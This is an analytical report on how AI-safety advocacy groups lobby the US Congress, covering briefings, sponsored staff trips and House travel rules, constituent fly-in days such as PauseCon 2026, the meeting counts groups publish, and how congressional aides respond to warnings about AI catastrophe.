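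Even a large turnout would be weak evidence that a briefing influences legislation. In October 2023, about 20 senators and 60 Senate aides attended at least part of the second AI Insight Forum, a closed session that then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three colleagues. VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* quotes participants who were pleased with how seriously the senators took the subject. A year later, the AP reported that there was still no movement on laws to regulate AI.

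The two weeks after the Sanders briefing were busy, but most of what happened had begun before it:

- On the day of the briefing, Rand Paul blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, to require an AI "kill switch", as Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reports.
- On 23 September, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Sanders was already planning such a bill before the briefing.
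- By 29 September, talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, write that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the November election. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had been negotiating since at least 10 September, and people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason.
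- On 30 September, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators split over whether slowing down would hand China the lead. Josh Hawley, the chairman, had announced an investigation of the break-in before the briefing took place.

None of this can be credited to the hour-long briefing with Hinton. It may have changed how some senators thought about bills already in progress, but the most promising talks on those bills ran into trouble within two weeks.

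A senator also has an advantage as host that no advocacy group has, because colleagues will at least read the invitation. But everyone knew this senator was the sponsor of a bill to pause AI, so the invitation wasn't quite the disinterested offer of help that Krovi described, even with no bill on the agenda.

### Universities and companies teach the same staff

The safety groups get only occasional hours with congressional aides, while Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) hosted aides for three days at its August 2024 boot camp in California. The aides came from both parties and both chambers. According to the timetable in Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*, they had an hour on the basic concepts of AI, followed the same day by sessions on risk, data, chips and the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Later they took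 part in a three-hour simulation of the National Security Council handling a crisis involving AI. By comparison, Torres's plan for a lobbying meeting gives seven minutes to how AI works and why it is dangerous.

The final list has 16 participants from the House, and few were junior. They included a chief of staff, three legislative directors, a senior policy adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson and the national security adviser to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. In 2023, Orpheus mostly met more junior aides.

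Stanford also taught a different idea of risk. The first day's session on making AI safe was about driverless cars and autonomous aircraft, and its organisers listed biased data, changing conditions and systems that can't explain their decisions as difficulties. These are real safety problems, and learning about them would help an aide ask any lobbyist better questions. But if a safety group later used "AI risk" to mean extinction, the same aide might think it meant these problems.

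Other universities ran shorter sessions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) mentions sessions by Princeton in May and June 2024, and one by Johns Hopkins that July for about 50 congressional staff. Johns Hopkins held its session in Washington, which made it easier for aides to attend.

AI companies can tell staff about models the public can't use, which universities and small advocacy groups don't have the knowledge to do. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios reports that the briefings covered new models with advanced hacking abilities and what these meant for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The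 briefings also covered White House accusations that Chinese organisations were copying American models on an industrial scale.

OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it did so regularly. A safety group briefing the same staff on the same models has to rely largely on what the companies choose to publish. It can still be useful by suggesting questions for staff to ask, such as which dangerous abilities a company tested for and what result would have stopped a release.

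Technology companies also teach staff by giving them tours. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how the ITI Institute, a technology industry nonprofit, flew a dozen aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The institute's parent body, the Information Technology Industry Council, was lobbying for a federal law that would override state laws.

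Four days after the aides came home, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of such a law. The trip can't explain most of the text, despite the suspicious timing, because a draft that long takes more than four days to write. The draft would stop states from making new AI rules for three years, which the industry wanted. It would also require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year, although the council and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. The trip was more likely to help the companies afterward, when the same aides would advise their members on changes to the draft and would know whom to call in Austin.

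A second organisation, the Innovative Future Collective, has taken senior House and Senate aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. The aides stayed at a five-star hotel and toured companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir. In *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, Moore (2026) found that 12 of the 15 members of the Collective's advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists. The Collective says its work lets lawmakers "directly witness AI's capabilities", and the Center for AI Policy said almost exactly the same about its exhibition of AI dangers.

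### The House travel rule

House Rule 25 restricts who may pay for such trips. A private sponsor has to fill in a form and send it to each aide it invites, and the aide has to submit it to the House Committee on Ethics at least 30 days before departure. The sponsor must state that no registered lobbyist is paying for any of the trip. It must also fit one of three descriptions on the form, which Stanford HAI completed for the boot camp:

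| Sponsor | Length of trip | Part a registered lobbyist may play |
|---|---|---|
| A university | No one-day limit | The ban on accompanying House guests does not apply |
| An organisation that neither employs nor retains a registered lobbyist | No one-day limit | May not accompany House guests |
| An organisation that employs or retains one | A one-day event, with one night's lodging, or two if the sponsor justifies the second | Only a negligible part in planning; may not accompany House guests |

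After the trip, the aide has 15 days to file a public report of the costs. Stanford spent $1,617.89 on flights, ground transport, three hotel nights and meals for Nicholas Adams, legislative director to the Florida Republican Laurel Lee. If travel for the other 15 House participants cost about the same, the total for all 16 was roughly $26,000, excluding any teaching costs.

The one-day limit applies to sponsors with their own lobbyists, so a lobbying organisation can run a longer programme through a separate body that has none. The ITI Institute's programme is three days long, so the institute presumably qualified as a sponsor without a lobbyist, even though its parent lobbies. Having lobbyists on an advisory committee doesn't necessarily bring a sponsor under the limit, because the form refers to lobbyists whom the sponsor employs or retains, which excludes unpaid advisers.

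Suppose an AI safety group with four employees wants to take ten House aides to San Francisco for three days to watch researchers test frontier models. At Stanford's prices, the travel would cost about $16,000. If the group's director is a registered lobbyist, the group can't sponsor the trip. It could invite the aides to a one-day event and put them up for a night, but the director could do almost none of the planning and couldn't travel with them, even though the director may be the only person in such a small group whom the aides know.

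Hiring an outside lobbying firm has the same effect, because the group then retains a lobbyist. The Center for AI Policy hired one, so it could have sponsored only one-day trips while the arrangement lasted.

A group that lobbies too little to register, and hires no registered lobbyists, can sponsor a longer trip if it can find the money. A larger group could follow the industry's example and set up a sister charity without lobbyists, but the charity would need its own accounts and staff. The group could also ask a university to host the trip. If the group contributed money or help, the university would have to name it as a sponsor and attach the group's disclosure form.

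Holding the event on Capitol Hill is simpler for most small groups because aides don't need a flight or a hotel. The Center brought researchers from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building, where aides could stop by between meetings.

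## What happens on a fly-in day?

On a fly-in day, an organisation brings voters to Washington to visit the offices of their own representative and senators. The organisers first train the visitors and give them all the same few requests. Staff in dozens of offices can then hear the same message within a day or two, mostly from people who live in the district or state. At one event, the Center for AI Policy filled a room in the Rayburn building with researchers and waited for aides to drop by.

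Fly-in days rely on congressional offices giving priority to their own voters. An aide can ignore a policy group's email for a month with little consequence, but a constituent who is ignored may remember it at the next election and tell the neighbours. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* says that most people never call or write to their congressional offices, let alone visit, so those who do have an outsized influence. The American Historical Association's *Congressional Meetings 101* (2026) has a phone script in which the caller gives a name, immediately says "I am a constituent", and asks for a 15-minute meeting, half the length PauseAI plans for.

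AI volunteers compete with other voters for time with members of Congress. In Roll Call's *Do's and Don'ts for Successful Fly-Ins* (2013), Bradford Fitch, then head of the Congressional Management Foundation, describes a fly-in season that runs from January to about June. Thousands of associations, nonprofits and companies send supporters to Capitol Hill in those months. A member commonly sees four to eight constituent groups a day while Congress is in session.

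### What staff report about constituent visits

The usual evidence that visits work comes from the foundation's surveys of congressional staff. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) compiles three surveys that asked how much different kinds of contact would influence an undecided member. The share of staff who thought in-person visits from constituents would have "some" or "a lot" of influence was 99 percent in 2004, 97 percent in 2010 and 94 percent in 2015. About 190 people answered the question in 2015, including chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants.

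Those figures are less impressive beside the others from the 2015 survey. Individually written emails scored 92 percent, phone calls 84 percent and a visit from a lobbyist 83 percent. Only form emails did badly, at 56 percent. On this measure, a volunteer who flies in has an advantage of just two percentage points over one who writes an individual email.

The gap is much wider if only the answer "a lot" counts. In slides for training lobby-day visitors, the Congressional Management Foundation reports that 54 percent of staff gave that answer for constituents' visits and 7 percent for lobbyists' visits. *We're Doing It Right!*, a page from RESULTS, an anti-poverty group that trains volunteers to lobby, cites a foundation poll of more than 250 staff, apparently the 2010 one, in which 46 percent thought face-to-face meetings had a lot of influence.

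These are still opinions about what would sway the boss, from people with good reason to say that voters count. They are also more than a decade old. An association for people who run trade associations helped pay for the 2017 report, and trade associations organise many fly-ins. Fitch and colleagues concede that many other factors affect a member's few high-profile decisions. A vote on restricting the most advanced AI would now be one of those decisions.

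*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes an experiment that tested how House offices respond when constituents ask for a meeting. It was run in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted cosponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 offices, all of one party, to request a half-hour meeting in the district for about a dozen of the group's local members. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only 64 offices, chosen at random, and called the visitors "concerned constituents" in its emails to the other 127.

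| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The legislative director, deputy chief of staff or anyone above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

More than half the offices agreed to see a group of ordinary constituents after at most two emails, but only about three of the 127 offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff. The results suggest that a volunteer should expect to meet an assistant or someone from the district office. The experiment can't show how much being a constituent helped, because every request was for a meeting with constituents.

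Constituents also tend to leave out what staff most want from them. In the 2015 survey, 91 percent of staff said it helped to learn how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9 percent said messages from constituents frequently included this. For personal stories, the figures were 79 and 18 percent. A food-bank manager can count the local families who would lose benefits, but a volunteer who fears extinction has a harder job, because the danger is the same in every district and the event hasn't happened. PauseAI's sample story is personal, but it describes a parent's fear rather than harm that has already occurred.

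### Encode's students and the coalition that replaced them

Many of Encode's first volunteers were too young to vote. Sneha Revanur founded the group, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, when she was 15. She had already joined a successful campaign against a plan to let an algorithm set bail terms. The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021) reports that critics called the algorithm racially biased, and compares Revanur's ambitions for digital rights with what Greta Thunberg's movement did for the climate. The group soon began campaigning on software that monitors students during exams.

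Encode Justice's peak size is uncertain. An interview on its website gives 900 young members in 30 countries, while an open letter from the group gives 600 students in 40 countries. Because its members were spread so widely, many would have had no member of Congress to visit.

Encode lists "weeks of action in Washington, D.C. to lobby on Capitol Hill" among its work. The list doesn't include dates, the number of students who took part or the number of offices they visited, so readers can't compare the results with those of other fly-ins.

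The group also held an event on Capitol Hill with Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats. They appeared with Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student who became a campaigner after someone made sexual deepfakes of her. According to ArcaMax, Mani was 14 when it happened and 17 in January 2026. She told school administrators "I will bring you a law" after they said that no law allowed them to hold anyone accountable.

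Mani could offer an aide the kind of story the surveys recommend, and two bills that addressed it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would make it a crime to publish such images and require websites to remove them. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Encode gives no date or attendance for the event. The event can't have won over the three senators, who already sponsored one bill or the other, but it could still put pressure on their colleagues. In December 2024, Encode (2024) and Americans for Responsible Innovation launched petitions urging the House to pass both bills before the end of the year. Mani later spoke at a roundtable that Cruz held with Melania Trump, where House leaders promised to advance the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act*.

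By then Encode was working with groups whose members had their own reasons to care about AI. Revanur explained the change in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. She said networks of unpaid high school and college students were very hard to build. Encode could get many of them to call their member of Congress or act together in a particular state, but she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes" and thought the results didn't justify the effort.

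Revanur's other reason was honesty. People disagree about AI, and many have only a vague opinion. An organisation that sends students to Congress as the voice of the public, or of young people, claims support it may not have. Encode now prefers to bring in groups that have already made up their minds and let them speak for themselves. These groups include mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, conservatives who put the family first, and Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who don't want software to copy their voices. An Encode employee runs monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies.

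This coalition's best-known work in Congress was opposing attempts to override state AI laws. Revanur admits that uniting such different people against a common enemy is much easier than getting them to support the same thing, which a safety group eventually needs to do. Encode tries to manage this by deciding in advance what it won't back. For example, its general counsel checks its partners' child-safety bills for threats to free speech.

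Revanur knows best what the student network cost and achieved, but she has published no figures, so others can't check her judgement. Her experience also applies best to teenagers. Adult voters who have followed the subject for years might do better. PauseAI US tried roughly this approach in April 2026.

### PauseCon, 11 to 14 April 2026

PauseAI US advertised PauseCon as its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying and promised that participants would meet with all their House and Senate offices. The first round of applications closed on 20 February, more than seven weeks beforehand, which left enough time to request the meetings.

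Volunteers spent Saturday travelling, socialising and having a group dinner. They came from New York, Texas and California, and from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. At some point before the meetings, they made signs for a protest and heard from local organisers. One organiser described going to a music festival to talk to people waiting in line, and several listeners decided to do the same.

At Sunday's training, the organisers told volunteers to be frank about their real fears, stay polite and obey the law. Connor Leahy, the guest speaker, advised them to propose a "multilateral agreement" rather than a "treaty", because a treaty specifically needs the Senate's approval. An attendee who otherwise admired the training thought this advice suited think-tank experts, and that worried constituents could just say "treaty", which is also short enough for a sign.

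Every volunteer was to begin by asking the member of Congress to support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. If the office wouldn't go that far, the volunteer was to ask the member to support the Hawley–Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act as a compromise. This order also suits a charity with a limit on its lobbying, because only the request to support the Act clearly counts towards the limit.

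Some members received extra requests because of their committees. Volunteers would ask those who dealt with foreign affairs or China for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and those on the Commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They would also ask senators on Commerce to push for a floor vote on the Evaluation Act. Even at the conference, some people considered the Act a serious transparency law, while others called it a messaging bill, meaning one that politicians introduce to make a point.

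Felix De Simone, the organising director, arranged meetings for at least sixty people. Neither the invitation nor the attendee's account gives the number of offices they visited. Sixty people with three offices each could hold up to 180 meetings, but fewer if people from the same state visit their shared senators together, as they often do. Where De Simone couldn't get an appointment, volunteers went to the office anyway, left their material and asked whom to contact later.

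The attendee, a New Jersey resident who came in a personal capacity, works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The account covers five offices, all of them Democratic:

- On Monday the attendee joined a constituent of Representative Rob Menendez, who did most of the talking because the attendee lives in another district.
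- Several New Jersey volunteers then tried Senator Cory Booker's office without an appointment. Nobody was free, and they left with a contact for later.
- On Tuesday an aide to Senator Andy Kim heard the group's case.
- The office of Representative Donald Norcross had moved its meeting earlier, so the attendee hurried across Capitol Hill and met two aides alone.
- The last meeting was with the office of Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso. De Simone had booked Escobar herself, but she was reportedly held up by a vote and could only look in to say hello.

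The attendee got meetings with two of the three offices that represent them and a contact at the third. The aides asked sensible questions. One asked how soon dangerous AI systems might arrive, and the attendee mentioned *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes its human developers within a few years. Another asked about relations with the AI companies. PauseAI US's official answer is that it doesn't work with them, but the attendee took over and gave a fuller reply based on conversations with other people in AI safety.

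The Escobar meeting was the attendee's favourite, because De Simone handled the policy while the attendee explained the technology. But neither lived in El Paso, and De Simone was standing in for a constituent who couldn't come. In a survey reported in Fitch's 2013 article, House chiefs of staff complained most, by far, about groups that promised constituents and brought other people. The change did no harm if the office knew about it, but otherwise the group was risking the advantage that got it the appointment.

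PauseAI also scheduled the protest for Monday, from 4 to 6 pm on the Capitol's West Front Lawn, with a police permit. The attendee thought it was well organised but noticed little interest from outsiders beyond a few passers-by who stopped to talk. The protest may have done more for the volunteers than for Congress, because people who have protested together and made friends are more likely to write to a congressional office again.

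For comparison, 25 MIT students and a postdoc visited 66 offices in two days on the same kind of trip that spring (MIT, 2025). They mainly asked for stable science funding, although some also raised AI policies. The offices represented 35 states and some committees, so a group of 26 can't have brought a constituent to all of them. Visiting many offices can therefore mean giving up some of the advantage of a fly-in. PauseAI US's missing total matters less than how many of its sixty volunteers met their own members' staff.

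### Which offices the volunteers reach, and who calls back

Where the volunteers live determines which members of Congress a fly-in reaches. The attendee's group had only Democrats to visit, and in April 2026 Republicans ran the committees. Democratic aides could pass on the requests for a treaty and a public statement, but their bosses couldn't schedule a hearing. One volunteer from a Republican committee chair's district might have helped more with getting a hearing than another ten from New Jersey. A change of majority can quickly reverse this, but a group that recruits wherever people already worry about AI has little control over whether its volunteers' representatives are in the majority.

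The volunteers also vary far more than a lobbyist's staff would. At PauseCon they included a machine-learning engineer and a young man whose voice and hands shook as he spoke. He came out of his representative's office delighted. A nervous voter may well seem sincere to an aide, but is less likely to answer a hard question about China well.

More training would probably help. The foundation gave 44 food-bank representatives more than 40 hours of training over four months, in two groups in 2015 and 2016. Of the aides who then met them, 97 percent found them "very prepared", while 12 percent of staff said this of the typical constituent. The comparison overstates the course's effect, because people who work for food banks already know their subject and these had volunteered for the training. Still, PauseCon had one day of training, whereas MIT holds several sessions before its visits. MIT's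 *Connecting research to policy on Capitol Hill* describes students practising on each other in mock meetings.

The attendee found it hard to tell how the half-hour meetings had gone, because aides are paid to make people feel heard. Some New Jersey colleagues had a more concrete result, a possible introduction to at least two more offices. PauseAI US told everyone to treat the meetings as a beginning, and the attendee intended to follow up.

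Following up means arranging the next meeting. MIT's students contacted their representatives' offices themselves, while De Simone did it for the PauseCon volunteers. That surely got more of the volunteers into meetings, but the attendee regretted not getting to practice what seemed like one of the hardest steps. Sixty people went home with an aide's name or a business card, and many of them had never booked a meeting.

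They don't have to return to Washington to use it. In the foundation's survey of chiefs of staff, 71 percent said their bosses had no preference between meeting constituents there and back home. One complained that Washington meetings "get disrupted more than we'd like", as Escobar's was. Local groups could take on these visits, and PauseAI US hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during 2026. At PauseCon, one local organiser described patiently contacting his representative's office for weeks until it relented.

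## How many meetings have the groups held, and what do the counts mean?

The Center for AI Policy has the largest total. In 2025 Green-Lowe reported 406 congressional meetings and 20 events since the Center's launch in June 2023. PauseAI US and ControlAI have published smaller figures, which cover shorter periods and fewer staff. Nearly every figure measures something slightly different.

At least three posts have given ControlAI's total for Congress. In March 2026 its chief executive, posting as Andrea (2026), put it at "90+ US congressional offices". In April Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that, with about one staff member, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and over 90 offices in the past five months. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) In May lgonza repeated both numbers but said the work took about nine months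 and 1.2 full-time staff. lgonza got data from ControlAI and belongs to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, so the May post can't serve as an independent check on the count.

| Source | Published | Period | Staff | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus | 2023 | May–June 2023 | One person | 50–70 meetings with congressional staff |
| PauseAI US | Late 2024 | From August 2024 | One person | 16 offices |
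| Green-Lowe, for the Center for AI Policy | 2025 | Just under two years | About six full-time, on average | 406 meetings and 20 events |
| PauseAI US | About September 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers |
| Miotti and colleagues, for ControlAI | April 2026 | Five months | About one | 18 members and over 90 offices |
| lgonza, on ControlAI | May 2026 | About nine months | About 1.2 full-time | 18 members, and staff at over 90 offices |
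| ControlAI's US page | Undated | Since mid-2025 | Not stated | "over 100 members of Congress and staff", also "100+ briefings" |

The table has no row for PauseAI US's April 2026 fly-in because the only published number, at least sixty, is the number of volunteers, not meetings. In late 2024, the group planned to reach more than fifty additional offices within six months. It is unclear from the group's later total whether it did, because that total includes state policymakers and doesn't separate first meetings from repeats.

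### Offices, meetings, people and briefings

The five office visits described in *reflections on pausecon 2026* produced four meetings with about five aides. The number of members of Congress met was zero, or one if Veronica Escobar's brief hello counts. PauseAI US could truthfully report any of these numbers. It could also overcount by accident, because several volunteers attended the meeting with Andy Kim's aide, and if each filed a report, that meeting would be counted several times.

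ControlAI's US page mixes its units in a similar way. "Over 100 members of Congress and staff" counts people, while "100+ briefings" counts sessions, and the two would match only if most briefings had an audience of one. One guess is that somebody added the 18 members to the 90 offices to get 108, which would count each office as one person. It is also unclear whether the 18 members' offices are among the 90. If they are, ControlAI may have reached only slightly more than 90 offices, and if they aren't, it reached at least 108.

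Andrea's March total of "279 lawmakers and 90+ US congressional offices" has a similar problem. The two figures can't be meaningfully added, because the first counts lawmakers from several countries and the second counts US offices.

Message counts rise even faster. Andrea reports more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, an average of about five each. An American who writes to one representative and two senators sends three messages.

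In the worst mix-up, Torres relabels García Martínez's 140 British briefings as congressional ones. About 42 percent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords, and 22 percent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Adding them to ControlAI's 90 offices would more than double its apparent record in Washington.

### Meetings per worker

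Dividing each group's count by its worker-months makes the groups easier to compare. The Center had about six full-time staff over roughly 23 months, or about 138 worker-months. But most groups don't send everyone to Capitol Hill, so dividing by the number of lobbyists might be fairer. Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying filings, lists three lobbyists for the Center in the second quarter of 2025, including Green-Lowe.

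| Count | Worker-months | Per worker per month | Share of 535 members' offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, all staff | 138 | 2.9 meetings | 76% at the very most |
| Center for AI Policy, three lobbyists | 69 | 5.9 meetings | 76% at the very most |
| PauseAI US, late 2024 | About 4 | About 4 offices | 3% |
| ControlAI, over five months | 5 | 18 offices | 17% |
| ControlAI, over nine months | 10.8 | 8 offices | 17% |

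The Center's figure of 76 percent is right only if it never visited the same office twice, which is certainly false. ControlAI's 17 percent would rise to 20 percent if the 18 members' offices were not already among the 90 counted, and would fall if some of the 90 belonged to committees.

ControlAI's rate falls by more than half, from 18 offices a month to eight, depending on the period chosen. A second employee joined in the last of the five months, but adjusting for that only lowers the 18 to about 15. ControlAI's Canadian rate is also lower over a longer period. In April, Miotti and colleagues credited one staff member there with briefing 89 lawmakers in "about half a year", and in May lgonza gave 100 lawmakers in about nine months. The April post may have left out the slow early months, when a new lobbyist mostly writes emails that nobody answers, but those months are still part of the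 work. ControlAI's US page also dates its briefings from mid-2025, about nine months before the April post, so eight offices a month seems the safer figure. It may be slightly too low, because the total stayed at "over 90" from March to May and may not have been updated.

Even so, ControlAI's employee seems to have visited more offices in a month than the Center's lobbyists held meetings, though that doesn't mean the Center was lazy.

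For most of its existence the Center had fewer than three professional lobbyists, so its real rate was probably higher than 5.9. Its staff were also writing a model bill, and Green-Lowe aimed to meet the same people repeatedly, whereas ControlAI was mostly introducing itself. A group can hold many introductory meetings in a short time. Orpheus held 25 to 35 meetings a month in 2023.

Miotti and colleagues estimate that a budget of $50 million a year would pay for about 18 advocates in Washington, who could in principle meet every member of Congress within three to six months. At the rates above, 8 to 18 offices per worker a month, 18 advocates would get through all 535 offices in under four months, if the last offices were as willing to meet as the first. ControlAI met 18 members of Congress themselves, or roughly two to four per worker a month, and at that pace 18 advocates would need between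 eight and eighteen months to meet every member. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that their advocates might spend much of their time with staff instead.

### Did the Center see most AI staff every quarter?

The Center averaged about 51 meetings a quarter. If each meeting was with a different person, that is enough to support Green-Lowe's claim of quarterly meetings with most AI policy staff, provided there are no more than 101 such staff.

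Every member's office has someone who handles AI, often alongside other subjects, so there are at least 535 such people, not counting committee staff. In an average quarter, the Center would have reached fewer than one in ten of them. The claim can only be about a core group of perhaps a hundred, such as the aides to the 28 senators on the Commerce Committee, their House counterparts and a few committee counsels.

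The average probably somewhat understates the Center's pace by the time Green-Lowe wrote, because the Center began with four volunteers and didn't reach ten staff until January 2025. If its meetings grew in step with its staff, it would by then have been holding about 85 a quarter, enough to cover most of a group of about 170. Some meetings probably included two aides. The claim is therefore believable for the offices that do most of the work on AI, but badly wrong for Congress as a whole.

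The total of 406 meetings doesn't show how many different people the Center met. It could have reached about that total by meeting 51 aides every quarter for two years, or by meeting 406 offices once each. The first pattern is much closer to what Green-Lowe describes and is a better sign of a working relationship, but it would mean that the Center had reached less than a tenth of Congress.

### What the totals leave out

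Of the American counts, only ControlAI's gives any indication of seniority, by separating members from offices. Green-Lowe doesn't say how many of the Center's 406 meetings were with legislative directors and committee counsels. If 200 were, the Center had unusual access for a group its size, but if only 20 were, most of its meetings were with junior aides who meet with almost anyone.

The totals also don't measure attention. A meeting counts as one whether the aide asks for the bill text or shows no interest. Event counts are even vaguer, since the Center's 20 events presumably include happy hours and the Rayburn exhibition as well as its panels. By a later count, it held eight congressional briefings, two more than its events page lists, and they reached over 150 staff. That is about 19 people per briefing, though the total may count the same aide more than once.

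Counting can also change what a group does. Miotti and colleagues like numerical targets because even a new graduate can be told to "make it go up", and because a number makes it harder for staff to fool themselves about their progress. They have a point, since it is easy to leave a friendly meeting thinking it went well. But the quickest way to raise a count of offices is to see whichever junior aide is free in an office nobody has visited, while going back to a legislative director who asked a hard question last month doesn't raise it at all. A target for meetings has the opposite fault, because a fifth coffee with a sympathetic aide counts as much as a first meeting with a committee's chief counsel.

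### Checking the numbers

Lobbying disclosures don't list individual meetings, so they can only make a total look more or less plausible. Legis1 puts the Center's lobbying spending from 2024 to mid-2025 at $531,720. Spread over 406 meetings, that is about $1,300 each, including preparation and research. The periods don't quite match, since some of the meetings took place in 2023, but the price seems reasonable for half an hour with two or three well-prepared people. The price would also seem reasonable if the Center had held 300 meetings.

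British ministers disclose their meetings. From those disclosures, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. But ControlAI mostly briefs ordinary members of Parliament, who don't have to disclose their meetings. Congress has no general register of meetings with members or their aides, so an outsider would need the group's own records or the offices' cooperation to check a group's count.

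Groups have decent reasons to keep those records private. Green-Lowe refused to name three offices that had accepted the Center's edits to their bills, because naming them would seriously breach Washington's norms. An aide who saw a private conversation described in a fundraising appeal might not agree to another conversation.

A group can publish a much more useful count without naming anyone. García Martínez comes closest, separating introductory briefings from follow-ups, and parliamentarians from their staff. An American version would also need the rank of the most senior person present, whether the office was personal or a committee's, the party, whether a constituent came, and what the visitors asked for. Six months of work might then look like this invented example:

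> We held 120 meetings with 70 offices, 45 of them new to us. A legislative director or someone more senior attended 30 of the meetings. Twelve offices asked us to come back, and two cosponsored the bill we had asked about.

A funder could check a sample of the entries against calendar invitations and follow-up emails.

The last part of that example, what offices did afterwards, is the hardest to record fairly. In Britain, ControlAI counts public declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers it has personally briefed. These are far easier to verify than meetings because anyone can look up a speech. For Congress, Miotti and colleagues list public statements and hearings among the results they expect, but give no tally. Such a tally would also include members who were going to speak up anyway, so to allow for that, the group would have to record what each member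 had said about AI before the first meeting.

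## How do staff and members respond to warnings of catastrophe?

The fullest early account of how staff reacted comes from Akash Wasil, who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in 2023 and wrote about them under the forum name Orpheus. The trip was Wasil's idea, and CAIS approved it. Before going, Wasil asked people who worked on AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent person told Wasil not to go.

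### Curious offices in 2023

Orpheus found aides surprisingly open-minded about extinction, after wondering whether they would dismiss it as science fiction. Orpheus and hath recount that the typical aide had about a hundred priorities, had found no time to learn about AI, and was delighted to meet someone who could explain what a large language model is or how many companies build frontier AI. Congress had no fixed views on the subject. Some aides even said they were worried about systems like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

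Lee's *AI Educators Flock to the Hill* describes many experts coming to teach Congress about AI, and quotes Senator Todd Young, a Republican in a new bipartisan group on the subject: "We're visiting hundreds of people." This supports Orpheus's account of curiosity in Congress. It also means that Orpheus was one of hundreds speaking to Congress, many of whom had come to talk about AI's benefits.

The aides Orpheus met were probably more open to these warnings than average, because most had answered a mass email to staff who handled technology. Aides who thought the subject silly could have ignored the email.

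Few of the worried aides planned to act on their concern. In about 10 percent of offices, or five to seven if each meeting was with a different office, the aide said the member was very interested and might introduce a bill or play a central part in someone else's. Those members were interested in AI in general, not necessarily in catastrophe. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. The more common attitude was "I'm glad someone else is thinking about this", and the staffers who held it expected neither themselves nor their bosses to work on the issue.

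Orpheus came to see this as normal, because very few people who accept that something threatens humanity conclude that they should work on it. Aides also have less choice than most people, because the member sets the priorities, and an aide who works for a month on a bill that never gets a vote has a month less for other subjects. Orpheus thought the meetings mostly moved AI risk slightly higher on offices' internal lists.

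Aides' friendliness is hard to interpret because politeness is part of their job. Orpheus put more weight on responses that took some effort, such as an introduction to a colleague, a draft the office was working on, or further questions weeks later. These came from a minority of the meetings.

It is also unclear which warnings the aides agreed with. Orpheus talked about "global security risks from advanced AI" and included loss of control in a longer list of dangers, but rarely made it the main point and later wished it had emphasized it more. An aide who agreed may have been thinking of terrorists with a bioweapon. The meetings are therefore weak evidence of how staff in 2023 would have responded to warnings about loss of control.

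### A colder year

PauseAI US's organiser made loss of control the main subject in talks with 16 offices between August and late 2024. The organiser chose offices from both parties and focused on the committees that handle technology. Many of the offices had apparently never heard that people might lose control of AI. The organiser reported that they were more receptive than one might expect, occasionally even to a pause.

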